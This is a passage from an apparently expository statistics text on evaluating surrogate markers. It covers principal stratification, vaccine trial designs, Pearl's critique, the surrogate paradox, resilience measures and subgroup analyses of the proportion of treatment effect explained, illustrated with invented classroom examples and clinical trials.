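The expressions for (0,0) and (1,1) compare people with the same observed S, which principal stratification was designed to avoid. If the teacher knows nothing about her pupils beyond the quiz, the formulas give effects of 0, 40 and 0 points in the morning class, so she would wrongly accept the quiz as a principal surrogate. In the evening class they give −10, 40 and −10, so she would wrongly reject it. Relying on principal ignorability therefore works only to the extent that the baseline characteristics capture whatever makes one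 stratum better at conversation than another, such as how keen a pupil is.

### How vaccine trials fill in the missing value

Vaccine researchers have a simpler version of the problem. If S is the immune response to a virus that no participant has encountered, S(0) is zero for everyone because a placebo produces no response. A person's stratum then depends only on S(1), which researchers can measure in the vaccine arm but not in the placebo arm.

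Follmann (2006), in *Augmented Designs to Assess Immune Response in Vaccine Trials*, proposed two ways to obtain it, using an HIV vaccine as his example. One is to give everyone an irrelevant vaccine, such as a rabies vaccine, before the trial starts. In the vaccine arm, researchers learn how well the response to the rabies vaccine predicts the response to the HIV vaccine. Because of randomisation, the same relationship holds in the placebo arm, so they can predict how each placebo recipient would have responded. This method requires that the prediction be reasonably accurate and that the rabies response not be related to HIV risk in some other way that the model ignores.

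The other design is to vaccinate the placebo recipients who are still uninfected when the trial ends and measure their response then. Subtraction then gives the number of infected placebo recipients who would have responded strongly. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people and half of the vaccine arm responds strongly. Because of randomisation, about 500 people in the placebo arm would have responded strongly too. If 900 placebo recipients remain uninfected and 450 of them respond strongly when vaccinated, then about 50 of the 100 infected recipients would have done so. The invented figures below show why this matters.

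| | Infected in the vaccine arm | Infected on placebo, if 450 of the 900 respond strongly | Infected on placebo, if 480 of the 900 respond strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong responders | 20 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Weak responders | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 80 of 500 |

In the vaccine arm alone, a strong response goes with a lower risk of infection. If there are 450 strong responders among those vaccinated at closeout, the vaccine prevented 60 percent of infections among strong responders and none among weak ones, as one would hope for from a proxy. If there are 480, the vaccine prevented no infections among strong responders, and a strong response identifies people who were less likely to catch the virus even without it. This design assumes that people respond at the end of the trial as they would have at the beginning.

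An application to shingles shows how much the exact choice of proxy can matter. In *Fold Rise in Antibody Titers*, Gilbert, Gabriel and colleagues (2014) analysed a trial of a vaccine that prevented about 70 percent of shingles cases in people aged 50 to 59. They estimated that efficacy was 0 percent for people whose antibodies would not rise in the six weeks after vaccination and 90 percent for people whose antibodies would rise 5.26-fold. The antibody level at six weeks did not predict efficacy on its own.

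The estimate of 0 percent for people whose antibodies do not rise matches what causal necessity requires. It depends on a model, because nobody observed how placebo recipients' antibodies would have responded to the vaccine. It also does not show that antibodies provide the protection. People whose antibodies rise may also have stronger responses from other immune cells. If those cells provide the protection, a new vaccine that raised only antibodies might protect nobody.

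### Pearl's objections

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, accepts the strata as a way of sorting people but objects to letting them determine which questions researchers ask.

One complaint is that principal stratification can isolate effects that bypass the proxy only for some people. A teacher may want to know, for all her pupils, how much of the app's benefit has nothing to do with the quiz. Principal stratification can tell her this only for pupils whose quiz score the app doesn't change, which leaves out everyone the app affects both through the quiz and by another route. If the app raised every pupil's score by two points, there would be no pupils left to compare, and the quiz would satisfy causal necessity automatically, whatever else the app did. Pearl gives the example of the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education, which principal stratification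 could define only in families where that income did not affect the father's education.

He cites VanderWeele (2008), who doubted that knowing whether such effects exist is always useful. Still, if the app helps pupils whose quiz result it leaves unchanged, it must work by some other route. If it doesn't help them, it may still work by another route in other pupils. In the evening class, for example, speaking practice could account for the whole 20-point gain among pupils who pass only with the app.

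Pearl's other complaint draws on Joffe and Greene's (2009) requirement that someone who knows a treatment's effect on the surrogate should be able to predict its effect on the outcome. Frangakis and Rubin's definition refers only to the study in which researchers recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. Pearl points out that a simple correlation is enough if nothing changes after that study, so any useful definition has to deal with changed conditions. He cites examples, constructed with Elias Bareinboim, of a variable that passes the test for a principal surrogate but is useless for prediction under new conditions, and of a perfect predictor that fails the test.

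This objection is hard to answer because a new app has its own S(1), so it sorts the same pupils into different strata, and what held in the old strata need not hold in the new ones. Gilbert, Gabriel and colleagues work within Frangakis and Rubin's framework in *Surrogate endpoint evaluation*, but they too describe correct inference in future studies as a chief purpose of a surrogate. Joffe and Greene's paper offers a partial defence. They distinguish methods that rely on the effect of S on Y from methods that look for an association between a treatment's effects on S and on Y, and they place principal stratification in the second group. Such an association can be useful for prediction even if S causes nothing, but an association across the strata of one trial is weaker evidence than one across many trials.

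Defenders of the framework reply to the complaint about bypassing effects that Pearl wants to know how well a pupil would converse if someone set her quiz result directly, which no trial does. *Understanding Causal Mechanisms through Principal Stratification*, a set of lecture slides, argues that the pair S(0), S(1) is essentially a trait of the person, so changing one of the values is like changing a characteristic she had before the trial. Some people might also be unable to reach the required value. For example, there may be no app that could make a particular pupil pass. Pearl quotes Rubin's view that direct and indirect effects are "generally ill-defined", and Rubin has argued that the potential outcomes of two measured variables confused even R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics.

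Pearl draws the opposite conclusion from Fisher's example. In the agricultural experiments that Fisher and William Cochran discussed, nobody controlled plant density or the number of eelworms in the soil, but both men still asked how much of a treatment's effect on the crop was due to changes in these things. Pearl sees no reason why a causal pathway should depend on whether anyone has the technology to manipulate it.

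Which side is right depends partly on the question. A vaccine developer who asks whether strong responders are better protected is asking about strata, and Pearl has no objection when the stratum itself is the subject. His example is a treatment's effect on patients who would survive with or without it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* questions even this use, because nobody knows who these patients are, and if they are few or do not exist, it is unclear how the result should influence a decision. The paper adds that estimating the effect requires assumptions about potential outcomes in both arms at once, and no real experiment could refute those assumptions.

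### Effects that vary within a stratum

A principal stratum can contain very different people. In the earlier example of pupils who do and do not hear Spanish at home, the app adds 5 points in one group and subtracts 5 in the other, both by a route other than the quiz. If this holds in every stratum and the app causes no pupil to fail who would otherwise pass, then in both groups half of the pupils fail either way, 20 percent pass only with the app, and 30 percent pass either way. In the two strata where the quiz result stays the same, +5 and −5 average to zero, so the quiz is a principal surrogate for the class as a whole but not for either group.

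Statisticians have responded by letting the effect in a stratum depend on observed characteristics. In place of one effect per stratum, Zhang and colleagues estimate

τ(u, x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people in stratum u with characteristics x.

The effect for the whole stratum is an average of the effects at each x, weighted by how common x is within the stratum. Nobody can see who is in the stratum, so the weights also have to be estimated. Under monotonicity, the share of people with characteristics x who are in (0,1) equals the difference between the arms in the share of such people with S = 1.

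They study a trial in Camden, New Jersey, that offered patients who were often in hospital extra help with managing their care. S is whether a patient engaged with the programme, which is a step towards the outcome and not a proxy for it. The trial found no significant effect on readmissions overall, but a later analysis found fewer readmissions among patients who had been likely to engage. Zhang and colleagues want to know whether the programme works equally well for everyone who engages. If it does, it would make sense to persuade more patients to engage, but if not, the programme itself may need to change.

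Much of the earlier work on such trials assumed that the programme has no effect on people whose engagement it does not change. This simplifies estimation, but for a proxy it amounts to assuming causal necessity, which is what researchers need to test. Zhang and colleagues use principal ignorability instead. One of their estimators remains valid if either of two statistical models is correct, but it can still be biased if the measured characteristics leave out something like keenness.

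Some measures that do not look like principal stratification rely on the same idea. For example, when Knowlton and Parast estimate PTE, the effect they treat as unexplained is an average over people with characteristics x for whom S(1) = S(0). They also mention a method by Roberts and colleagues (2021) that follows Frangakis and Rubin more closely and assesses the surrogate conditional on baseline characteristics.

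### Choosing a proxy for the worst case

In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of possible accounts of how a person's results in the two arms are related, rather than assuming one. They look for the use of the proxy that performs best under the least favourable account.

Write ΔS for S(1) − S(0) and ΔY for Y(1) − Y(0), and suppose an analyst predicts each person's ΔY as β · ΔS. The utility of the proxy is the reduction in average squared error compared with ignoring it:

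U(β) = E[ΔY²] − E[(ΔY − β · ΔS)²] = 2β · E[ΔS · ΔY] − β² · E[ΔS²].

Setting β to zero means ignoring the proxy and gives a utility of zero. A negative utility means that the proxy misleads more than it helps. The trial shows how S and Y are related within each arm, but E[ΔS · ΔY] also depends on how each person's values in one arm relate to her values in the other. For every β, the method finds the allowed relationship that makes U(β) smallest, and it then chooses the β for which this minimum is largest. (The full version allows several proxies and curved functions of them.)

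The morning class shows how cautious this is. Assuming monotonicity, its records are consistent with an effect of anywhere from −20 to +100 points on pupils who pass only with the app. Zero is the only safe choice of β, because a positive β would have negative utility if the effect were −20, as would a negative β if it were +100. This is so even though the Prentice criterion holds perfectly. Baseline characteristics can help, because they explain some of the relationship between a person's results in the two arms. If keen pupils do well with or without the app, recording keenness rules out some of the least favourable possibilities.

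If the worst-case utility is positive, the product of β · ΔS and ΔY is positive on average under every relationship the analyst allowed. A positive value does not by itself rule out the surrogate paradox. It also does not rule out a subgroup in which S and Y move in opposite directions, because the guarantee is only about the average over the whole population. A worst-case utility of zero does not prove that the proxy is invalid.

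In simulations, Liu and colleagues compared their robust method with one that assumes a person's results in the two arms are independent. When baseline characteristics were weak predictors, the independence method could do worse than ignoring the proxy, while the robust method kept β close to zero. When they were informative, the independence method sometimes predicted better because it was less conservative.

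They also applied both methods to trials in chronic kidney disease. S was the change in glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, after 18 months, and Y was the change after two years. They aimed to predict the effect on Y of a very-low-protein diet with supplements, compared with a low-protein diet, in MDRD-B, a trial of 255 patients. The directly measured effect was 1.66 (standard error 0.72). The robust measure in the table is the worst-case utility, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and standard errors are in brackets.

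| Trial used to learn β | Patients | Robust measure | Robust prediction | Prediction assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A (low-protein against usual diet) | 584 | 0.28 (0.18) | 2.34 (2.75) | 2.33 (9.20) |
| DAPA-CKD (dapagliflozin) | 4,041 | 0.60 (0.27) | 1.25 (0.72) | 1.46 (1.48) |
| ALTITUDE (aliskiren) | 8,150 | 0.00 (0.25) | 0.00 (2.17) | 3.88 (8.42) |

The prediction was both close and fairly precise only for DAPA-CKD. For ALTITUDE, the largest trial, the robust method in effect discarded the proxy and wrongly predicted no effect. The independence method predicted more than twice the measured effect, with a very large standard error.

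This should have been an easy test, because S and Y are the same measurement taken six months apart. But the method makes the strong assumption that patients of the same age, sex and initial kidney function have the same distribution of potential outcomes in both trials. That might be reasonable if the trials differed only in whom they recruited, but they also tested different treatments, and there is no obvious reason why kidney function should respond to dapagliflozin as it does to a change of diet.

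## How differences between subgroups make a proxy fail

In group x, an intervention's effect on the objective Y is d(x) + b(x) · e(x), where d(x) is the effect that bypasses the proxy S, e(x) is the effect on S, and b(x) is the change in Y per unit change in S. Even if every group follows this rule exactly, the average proxy score can rise while the average objective falls.

### The term that a pooled proxy misses

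Suppose for now that nothing bypasses the proxy, so d(x) is zero in every group. The average effect on Y is then the average of b(x) · e(x), with each group weighted by its share of the population. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

average effect on Y = mean(b) · mean(e) + cov(b, e).

Let b be a subgroup's gain in the true objective per point of the proxy, and e the intervention's effect on the proxy in that subgroup. The average gain in the true objective is the average of b times the average of e, plus the covariance of b and e across subgroups. A pooled analysis that only multiplies the two averages omits the covariance. The covariance is negative if the intervention raises the proxy most in the subgroups where each point adds least to the true objective, and zero if either b or e is the same in every subgroup.

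Suppose each extra quiz point adds one point of conversation for 80 percent of the Spanish teacher's pupils but takes away two points for the other 20 percent, perhaps because they learn words only by giving up time they would have spent talking. Averaged across pupils, an extra quiz point adds 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 points of conversation. The teacher compares a flashcard app, which raises everyone's quiz score equally, with a word game, which appeals mostly to the 20 percent.

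| | Quiz gain, majority (b = +1) | Quiz gain, minority (b = −2) | Average quiz gain | Effect predicted from mean(b) | Actual effect on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashcards | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.4 |
| Word game | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 | +0.48 | −1.2 |

If she chose by quiz scores, she would pick the word game. It adds 0.4 points of conversation through the majority (0.8 × 0.5 × 1) but takes away 1.6 through the minority (0.2 × 4 × 2). With these exchange rates and group sizes, an app does net harm if it raises the minority's scores more than twice as much as the majority's.

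Validating the quiz on the flashcards would not have protected her. She would have found that each point gained on the quiz corresponded to 0.4 points gained in conversation. That rate is correct for the flashcards, but the rate for the word game is −1. The rates differ because each is an average of b across the groups, weighted by how much the app changes each group's quiz score.

The correlation between quiz scores and conversation could mislead her even more. If both groups have the same average score, the slope in the pooled data weights each group's b by its size and the variance of its scores. With a variance of 4 in the majority and 1 in the minority, the slope is (0.8 × 4 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 × 2) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.82. The minority barely affects the correlation because its scores vary so little on their own, but this low variance does not limit how far an app can move them.

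The same arithmetic applies if x stands for a class of intervention instead of a group of people. If the minority's scores are the easiest to raise, a search for the highest average S will tend to find something like the word game.

### Harm when the exchange rate is positive everywhere

A proxy can rise and fall with the true objective in every group and still mislead on average. Suppose each quiz point corresponds to 0.2 points in conversation for half of the pupils and 3 points for the other half. A new app raises the first half's quiz scores by 2 and lowers the second half's by 0.5. The average quiz score rises by 0.75, and multiplying by the mean of 1.6 conversation points per quiz point predicts a gain of 1.2 points in conversation. The actual effect is an average loss of 0.55 points (0.5 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = −0.55).

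Averaging causes the problem here because it treats a quiz point as equally valuable whoever gains it. The teacher could catch this without measuring conversation, because a breakdown of quiz scores by group would show that one half had got worse. The word game raises the quiz scores of both groups, so a breakdown would not reveal its harm, and she has to measure conversation in the minority to find it.

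### The surrogate paradox and its sources

In Chen, Geng and Jia's version of the surrogate paradox, the surrogate S must have a positive average causal effect on the outcome Y, not just a positive association with it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces Chen, Geng and Jia's invented example of a drug for irregular heartbeats. The example has two kinds of patient, whom doctors cannot tell apart, and the drug affects survival only through heart rhythm.

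| Hidden group | Share of patients | Steady rhythm, no drug → drug | Survival, unsteady → steady rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm is vital | 30% | 98% → 79% | 0% → 98% |
| Rhythm hardly matters | 70% | 2% → 99% | 98% → 99% |

On average, the drug raises the share of patients with a steady rhythm by 62.2 percentage points, and a steady rhythm raises survival by 30.1 points. Multiplying these effects gives a predicted rise in survival of almost 19 points, but survival falls by 4.9 points, from 97.4 to 92.5 percent, because the drug steadies the hearts of patients who hardly need a steady rhythm to survive and disturbs the hearts of those who do. The app that helped one half of the pupils and set back the other had the same structure, except that here doctors cannot break down the results by group. Yin and colleagues show that if no hidden factor influences both S and Y, and the treatment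 affects Y only through S, the covariance is zero and the treatment's average effect on Y is the product of the two average effects.

The example probably does not describe what happened in the real arrhythmia trial, which randomised only patients whose proxy had appeared to respond.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that VanderWeele (2013) proposed for judging the risk that a proxy will fail. Might the treatment have a negative direct effect on the objective? Might confounding explain the positive association between the proxy and the objective? Might the treatment change the proxy in different people from those whose objective depends on the proxy?

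Each question corresponds to a different error in the formula. A harmful direct effect makes the average of d negative, and the intervention does net harm if that average is less than −mean(b) · mean(e) − cov(b, e). Confounding makes the observed slope differ from the true b, as with the CD4 counts of pregnant women with HIV. The true b might be zero or negative even if the observed slope is steeply positive.

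The covariance is negative when the treatment raises the proxy in some people but the proxy improves the outcome only in others. Suppose an app raises quiz scores by one point in half of a class, where quiz scores have no effect on conversation. In the other half, each quiz point improves conversation by one point, but the app doesn't raise scores. Multiplying the average effects predicts a gain of 0.25 points in conversation, but the actual gain is zero. Without a direct effect on conversation, the app could make it worse on average only by also lowering some pupils' scores or raising the scores of pupils for whom b is negative.

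These sources can overlap. In the arrhythmia example, the hidden groups differ in how the drug affects them and in how much heart rhythm affects their outcomes, and Yin and colleagues attribute the paradox to the hidden factor's influence on both S and Y. Confounding of the observed association is not enough by itself to produce the paradox under Chen, Geng and Jia's definition, but it is enough under looser definitions that require only a positive association.

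### Harm that the average conceals

An intervention can also improve the average objective while harming many people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* gives the example of warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes serious bleeding in some patients. The drug may kill a few patients even if lowering the risk of stroke is good for all of them.

The paper defines its version, the individual surrogate paradox, by the share of people harmed. Let c₁ be an upper limit on the share whose proxy the intervention worsens, and c₂ an upper limit on the share for whom a higher proxy worsens the objective. The paradox occurs if the intervention worsens the objective for more than c₁ + c₂ of the population. In the simplest case both limits are zero, so any harm is paradoxical and must occur through a route that bypasses the proxy. In one constructed example with both limits at zero, the average of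 the objective, Y, rises by 3 percentage points although the intervention harms 23.5 percent of people.

This definition is useful for studying subgroups because if researchers exclude the individual paradox in a population with both limits at zero, they also exclude it in every subgroup, including those nobody thought to check. The average version can still occur in a subgroup even when it has been excluded in the whole population.

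The difficulty is that nobody can observe how many people an intervention harms. A trial can only set limits. When S and Y each have two values, one upper limit is

share harmed ≤ c₁ + P(Y = 1, S = 0 | Z = 0) + P(Y = 0, S = 1 | Z = 1).

Anyone harmed would have Y = 1 without the intervention and Y = 0 with it. She is included in the first probability if her proxy would be poor without the intervention, and in the second if it would be good with the intervention. Otherwise, the intervention turns her proxy from good to poor, which happens to at most a share c₁ of people. The share harmed also cannot exceed P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) or P(Y = 0 | Z = 1).

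These limits can be very loose. In the pooled class that met the Prentice criterion exactly, 14 percent of pupils without the app failed the quiz but could converse, and 15 percent of those with it passed but could not. Even if the app makes nobody fail the quiz, the limit is 14 + 15 = 29 percent. The records are therefore consistent with 29 percent of pupils being able to converse without the app but not with it, even though the average rises by 10 points.

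A version of causal necessity assumes that the app does not affect whether a pupil can converse if the pupil's quiz result stays the same. Without the app, 14 percent of all pupils fail the quiz but can converse, and with it 10 percent do. Under this assumption, only the difference, 4 percent of pupils, could lose their ability to converse, so the limit falls from 29 to 4 percent. But the assumption is false in that class, so the paper also calculates limits that allow a chosen share of people to violate it.

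### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Three conditions together guarantee that an intervention does not lower average Y. They are similar to the conditions that keep PTE between 0 and 1. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) traces the three conditions to Wang and Taylor (2002).

- Higher S goes with higher Y: E[Y | S = s, Z = 1] never falls as s rises.
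- The intervention shifts S upwards: P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s.
- People with the intervention do at least as well at equal S: E[Y | S = s, Z = 1] ≥ E[Y | S = s, Z = 0] for every s.

First, the proof replaces the intervention arm's distribution of S with the other arm's, which is lower. This cannot raise average Y, because higher S goes with higher Y. It then replaces the intervention arm's Y at each value of S with the other arm's, which is no higher. The result is average Y without the intervention, so the intervention cannot have lowered average Y.

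The upward shift is a stronger requirement than a higher average. An app that greatly raised most scores but lowered the weakest pupils' scores would not meet it.

This argument holds under randomisation, even if something unmeasured affects both S and Y. In the arrhythmia example, trial data would show the failure, because among people with an unsteady rhythm, about 97 percent survive without the drug and 10 percent with it. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) uses similar conditions to screen gene activity as a proxy for the antibody response to influenza vaccination.

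All three conditions can hold for a whole population while the paradox occurs in half of it. The pooled class meets them even in the version where the app leaves pupils without Spanish at home worse off. The comparison at equal S fails for those pupils, and the pooled data satisfy it only because the differences in the two groups cancel out.

VanderWeele's version therefore requires the conditions to hold at every value w of the characteristics that might confound S and Y. If they do, the average effect in each group is zero or better. The conditions can hold within every group even when they fail in the pooled data. In the earlier class where keenness affected both the quiz and conversation, they hold for keen pupils and for the others, but the pooled comparison at equal S fails.

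*Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022) makes explicit that requiring the conditions in every subgroup also means the effect can differ between subgroups in size but not in direction. So if the average effect is zero, the effect must be zero in every subgroup. This makes it easier to test for an effect, but it assumes that a drug doesn't help some patients and harm others, which may be what researchers want to find out.

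Researchers can check the upward shift in any trial that records S, including a new one without Y, and can do so separately in each subgroup they have identified. The other two conditions involve Y, so researchers can check them only in completed studies that measured Y. Small subgroups may have too few people at each value of S to detect a violation. If w includes something unmeasured, no data can confirm that the conditions hold at every value of it. Hsiao and colleagues add that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that violates one may still lead to the right conclusion.

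Yin and colleagues take another approach, asking how large the effect of S on Y has to be to exclude the paradox. They assume that S and Y have two values, that the intervention works only through S, and that an earlier study provides γ, the average effect of S on Y. Then

effect of Z on Y ≥ γ − P(S = 0 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1, S = 1 | Z = 0).

If the right-hand side is positive, the paradox cannot occur. In the arrhythmia example it is 0.301 − 0.070 − 0.302 = −0.071, so the warning is correct. The paper's full criterion also includes a second bound of this kind. Whenever the full criterion fails, some account with the paradox fits the same data, so no criterion using only these data could correctly rule out the paradox in more cases.

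The criterion can still be too demanding to be useful. Yin and colleagues applied it to the ACCORD blood pressure trial, with normal blood pressure after a year as S and survival at ten years as Y. They assumed that normal blood pressure raises survival by 1.35 percentage points. The effect of intensive treatment on survival could then be anywhere from −33.1 to +16.5 points. To exclude the paradox, normal blood pressure would have to raise ten-year survival by 68.8 points. Most people survive ten years anyway, so no treatment could raise survival that much, and failing this test is weak evidence against blood pressure as a proxy.

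### When the mix of people changes

A proxy can also fail in a new population because the mix of groups is different, even if nothing has changed within any group. The flashcards raise every quiz score by one point. In a school where 20 percent of pupils have an exchange rate of −2 and the rest have a rate of 1, conversation improves by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. In a school where 40 percent have the negative rate, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The effect becomes negative once that group makes up more than a third of the school. Quiz scores rise by one point in both schools, so they can't be used to detect the difference.

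If the teacher knows which group each student belongs to, she can estimate the effect in each group separately and weight it by that group's share of the new school. Liu and colleagues do this for many characteristics at once, giving more weight to trial patients who resemble people in the target population. Their method needs only baseline data from the target population, but reweighting by age does not help if the relationship between the proxy and the true outcome depends on a gene that nobody recorded.

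A new population may also start from a different level of the proxy. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, simulated earlier studies in which the proxy, S, averaged 3 without treatment and 4 with it. In a simulated new study, the averages were 4.75 and 5.25. The treatment still improved S, and the relationships between S and the true outcome, Y, varied around the same straight lines as before, but the probability that the treatment harmed Y in the new study was 0.586.

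A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose average Y equals S without treatment and 2 + 0.5 · S with it. In the earlier studies, treatment raises average Y from 3 to 4. In the new study, it lowers average Y from 4.75 to 4.625. Above S = 4, where the two lines cross, treated people do worse on average than untreated people with the same S. Researchers who had seen few patients above that point could easily have missed this reversal.

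### How much change a proxy can withstand

Since researchers rarely know how a new population differs, Hsiao and colleagues ask how much the relationship between S and Y could change before a treatment that improves S might harm Y. They use an earlier study that measured both to estimate two curves, which give the average Y at each value of S with and without treatment. They then bend both curves at random several hundred times, each time applying them to the S values from a new study that measured only S and calculating the treatment's effect on Y.

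The resilience probability is the share of repetitions in which the effect is negative, so a low value is good, despite the name. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects, such as the tenth. The resilience set contains every amount of bending for which that bound is zero or higher.

They tried the method on two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The proxy was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the objective was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial had both measurements for 830 patients, and the new one had only CD4 counts for 352. The resilience probability was 0.014, with a standard error of about the same size, and the resilience bound was 0.41, which suggests a low risk of harm.

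That reassurance depends on how far the researchers let the curves deviate. One earlier study is not enough to estimate how much such curves vary between studies, so they chose the amount themselves. In the version they used, the simulated effects follow a normal distribution centred on the effect that the unaltered curves predict. A 0.014 probability of an effect below zero means this prediction is about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Doubling the allowed deviation would raise that probability to about 0.14 and push the tenth percentile of the effects below zero. The new trial lacked data on the amount of virus, so it cannot be used to check the 0.014 estimate.

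Hsiao and Parast remove some of this arbitrariness by using several earlier studies to estimate how much the curves vary. With ten simulated studies of 200 people each, flexible curves gave estimates close to the true probability of harm, such as 0.757 when it was 0.770 and 0.034 when it was 0.029. In one setting where the true probability was 0.078, assuming straight lines instead gave an estimate of 0.838.

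Their test on real data is less convincing. They used data from schizophrenia patients randomly assigned to risperidone or haloperidol, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The proxy was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the objective was improvement on a 30-item scale. They held back two psychiatrists' results and used those of 26 others to predict them. The resilience probability was 0.15 for a psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and 0.02 for one whose patients did not. These are in the right order, but their standard errors, 0.345 and 0.308, are far larger than the difference between them. Some psychiatrists had as few as six patients on each drug, so the paradox among the first psychiatrist's patients could itself have been due to chance.

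Both methods also treat the S values as fixed and let only the curves vary. Hsiao and Parast acknowledge that this could be wrong if some underlying mechanism makes the two vary together. Differences between subgroups can be such a mechanism. If a new population contains more pupils who love word games and for whom a higher quiz score means less conversation, quiz scores rise further while the exchange rate falls. Randomly bending the curves around their old shapes will tend to understate this risk. Hsiao and Parast suggest adding baseline characteristics to their model, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* does for an older method that assumes normally distributed data.

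## Clinical trials re-analysed subgroup by subgroup

If a trial recorded the proxy, the objective and the patients' characteristics, researchers can re-analyse its data to check whether the proxy worked equally well for everyone. In *Testing for Heterogeneity in the Utility of a Surrogate Marker*, Parast, Cai and Tian (2021) estimate the proportion of treatment effect explained (PTE) by the proxy at each value of a characteristic measured before treatment, such as age. They then test whether the PTE is the same at every value.

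### PTE as a function of a patient characteristic

For patients with W = w, the calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract the average Y of untreated patients from the average Y of treated patients. This is the total effect, Δ(w).
2. In each arm, estimate the average Y at every value s of the proxy. Call these averages μ₁(s, w) with treatment and μ₀(s, w) without it.
3. Average the difference μ₁(s, w) − μ₀(s, w) over the values of S that untreated patients have. This is the effect that remains when the proxy is held fixed, Δ_S(w).
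4. Calculate PTE(w) = 1 − Δ_S(w) / Δ(w).

If W has only two values, such as hearing Spanish at home or not, this gives one PTE for each group. If W is a number, few patients share the same value, so statisticians use smoothing. To estimate an average at W = 60, they include patients with W near 60 and give the nearest ones the most weight. Smoothing lets the estimated PTE vary with W along a curve of any shape, but it requires a large sample.

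Parast's *Assessing Heterogeneity in the Utility of a Surrogate Marker* provides software for this analysis that accepts both numerical and categorical patient characteristics. With a numerical characteristic, a test can check for any departure from a constant PTE or only for a steady rise or fall. The narrower test is better at detecting a steady change, but it can miss a PTE that is high in the middle of the characteristic's range and low at both ends.

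The statisticians' example is ACTG 320, a trial of HIV drugs that Hsiao and colleagues also used in their work on resilience. It recruited patients with CD4 counts of 200 or less and gave two drugs to 412 of them and the same kind of combination plus indinavir to 418. Both analyses define S as the change in CD4 count and Y as the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Both changes are measured over the same 24 weeks, so the proxy saves money but not time. PTE varied significantly with patients' CD4 counts at the start of the trial, and the proxy was strongest in patients who started with low counts.

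This result is hard to interpret because PTE can differ between groups even if the proxy is equally good in all of them. Suppose each point of S is worth one point of Y in two groups, and the treatment adds another 2 points of Y by a route that bypasses S. If the treatment raises S by 8 points in the first group, PTE is 8/10, or 80 percent. If it raises S by 2 points in the second, PTE is 2/4, or 50 percent. The two PTEs differ only because the treatment affects S by different amounts. To find out whether the proxy itself works differently between groups, researchers have to examine the parts of the ratio separately and check whether the effect that bypasses S or the relationship between S and Y varies.

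In the HIV example, the virus destroys CD4 cells, so the drugs probably raise the CD4 count by suppressing the virus. The objective would then affect the proxy, not the other way round. PTE can still measure how much of the difference in Y disappears after adjustment for S, but it can't be read as the share of the effect that passes through CD4 cells.

### Testing a treatment with a proxy of uneven strength

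The proxy can mislead when researchers use it in a new trial with a different mix of patients. The same three statisticians address this in *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect*. From an earlier study that measured both S and Y, they estimate the average Y of untreated patients at each value of S. In the new trial, they measure only S, convert each patient's S into the expected Y, and compare the averages of the two arms.

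The re-analyses use the untreated patients' curve for both arms. The result therefore omits any benefit that bypasses the proxy, so it should be a lower bound on the true effect. An invented example with men and women shows how that bound can fail.

In the earlier study, half of the patients are women. The treatment raises the average S from 5 to 10 in both sexes. Average Y depends on S as follows:

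| | Untreated | Treated | Total effect on Y | Part captured by the untreated curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 + 3 · S | 3 + 5 · S | 53 − 16 = 37 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Men | 14.8 · S | 15 · S | 150 − 74 = 76 | 14.8 × 5 = 74 |

If the researchers ignore sex, they average the two untreated curves and get 0.5 + 8.9 · S. Since the treatment raises S by 5, they predict an effect of 8.9 × 5 = 44.5 in every new trial, whoever takes part.

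| New trial | True effect | Prediction ignoring sex | Prediction accounting for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% women | 38.95 | 44.5 | 17.95 |
| 95% men | 74.05 | 44.5 | 71.05 |

In the trial with mostly women, the prediction that ignores sex is higher than the true effect, so it is no longer a lower bound. It counts each point of S as 8.9 points of Y, but the correct average for these patients is about 3.6. In the trial with mostly men, the same prediction is much too low, so the researchers might miss a real effect.

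The corrected test uses a separate untreated curve for each value of W. For the trial with mostly women, it predicts 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 74 = 17.95. This is a valid lower bound, but it is further from the true effect than the uncorrected estimate of 44.5. The uncorrected estimate overvalues the change in S by 26.55 points and leaves out 21 points of benefit that bypass S, and these errors partly cancel. The correction removes only the first error. The remaining error has a predictable direction, which helps someone who wants to avoid claiming too much, but 17.95 is not a good estimate of the effect.

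The paper gives PTE for the women as 67 percent in one place and 41 percent in another. Both figures follow from the curves in the example, but they hold S at different values. With S held at the untreated average of 5, the treatment still adds 12 of its 37 points, so PTE is about 67 percent. With S held at the treated average of 10, it adds 22 points, so PTE is 41 percent. Earlier researchers have tended to call a proxy strong if PTE is at least 60 to 75 percent, so the choice of where to hold S could alone decide whether the proxy is acceptable for women.

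The three statisticians also simulated trials in which the proxy's strength depended on a numerical characteristic. The earlier study had 1,800 patients and each new trial had 600. The table gives the average estimate over 500 repetitions, followed in brackets by the power, the share of repetitions in which the test detected the effect.

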